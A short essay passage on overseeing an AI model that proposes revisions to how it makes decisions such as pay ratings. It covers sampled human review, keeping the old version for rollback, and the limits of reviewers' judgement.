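One safeguard is to let the model propose revisions but not adopt them. It could list the earlier verdicts that a revision would change, and people could examine those before deciding whether to adopt it. Suppose a revision would change 300 out of 10,000 decisions about pay, and a tenth of the changes are bad. A random sample of 30 changes would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one bad one. The developer would also keep the old version, to restore it if problems appeared later.

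However, the reviewers would judge the sample by the concept they already have, so a real improvement could look like an error to them, as it might have to the judges in Mills's example. They are therefore better at catching the model's mistakes than at correcting their own. Including the people whose cases the revision changes would help, as would requiring reviewers to give reasons that others can challenge.

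Restoring the old version doesn't undo everything either. A defendant can't get back the months she spent in jail because of a bad rating. Jacobs and Wallach also observe that measures shape how people understand the thing they measure. After five years of salaries proposed by the chatbot, staff may think those salaries fair because they are used to them, in which case their approval would be poor evidence that the revision was good. A cautious developer would therefore begin with easily reversed decisions, such as proposed salaries, and leave some firms on the old standard for comparison.
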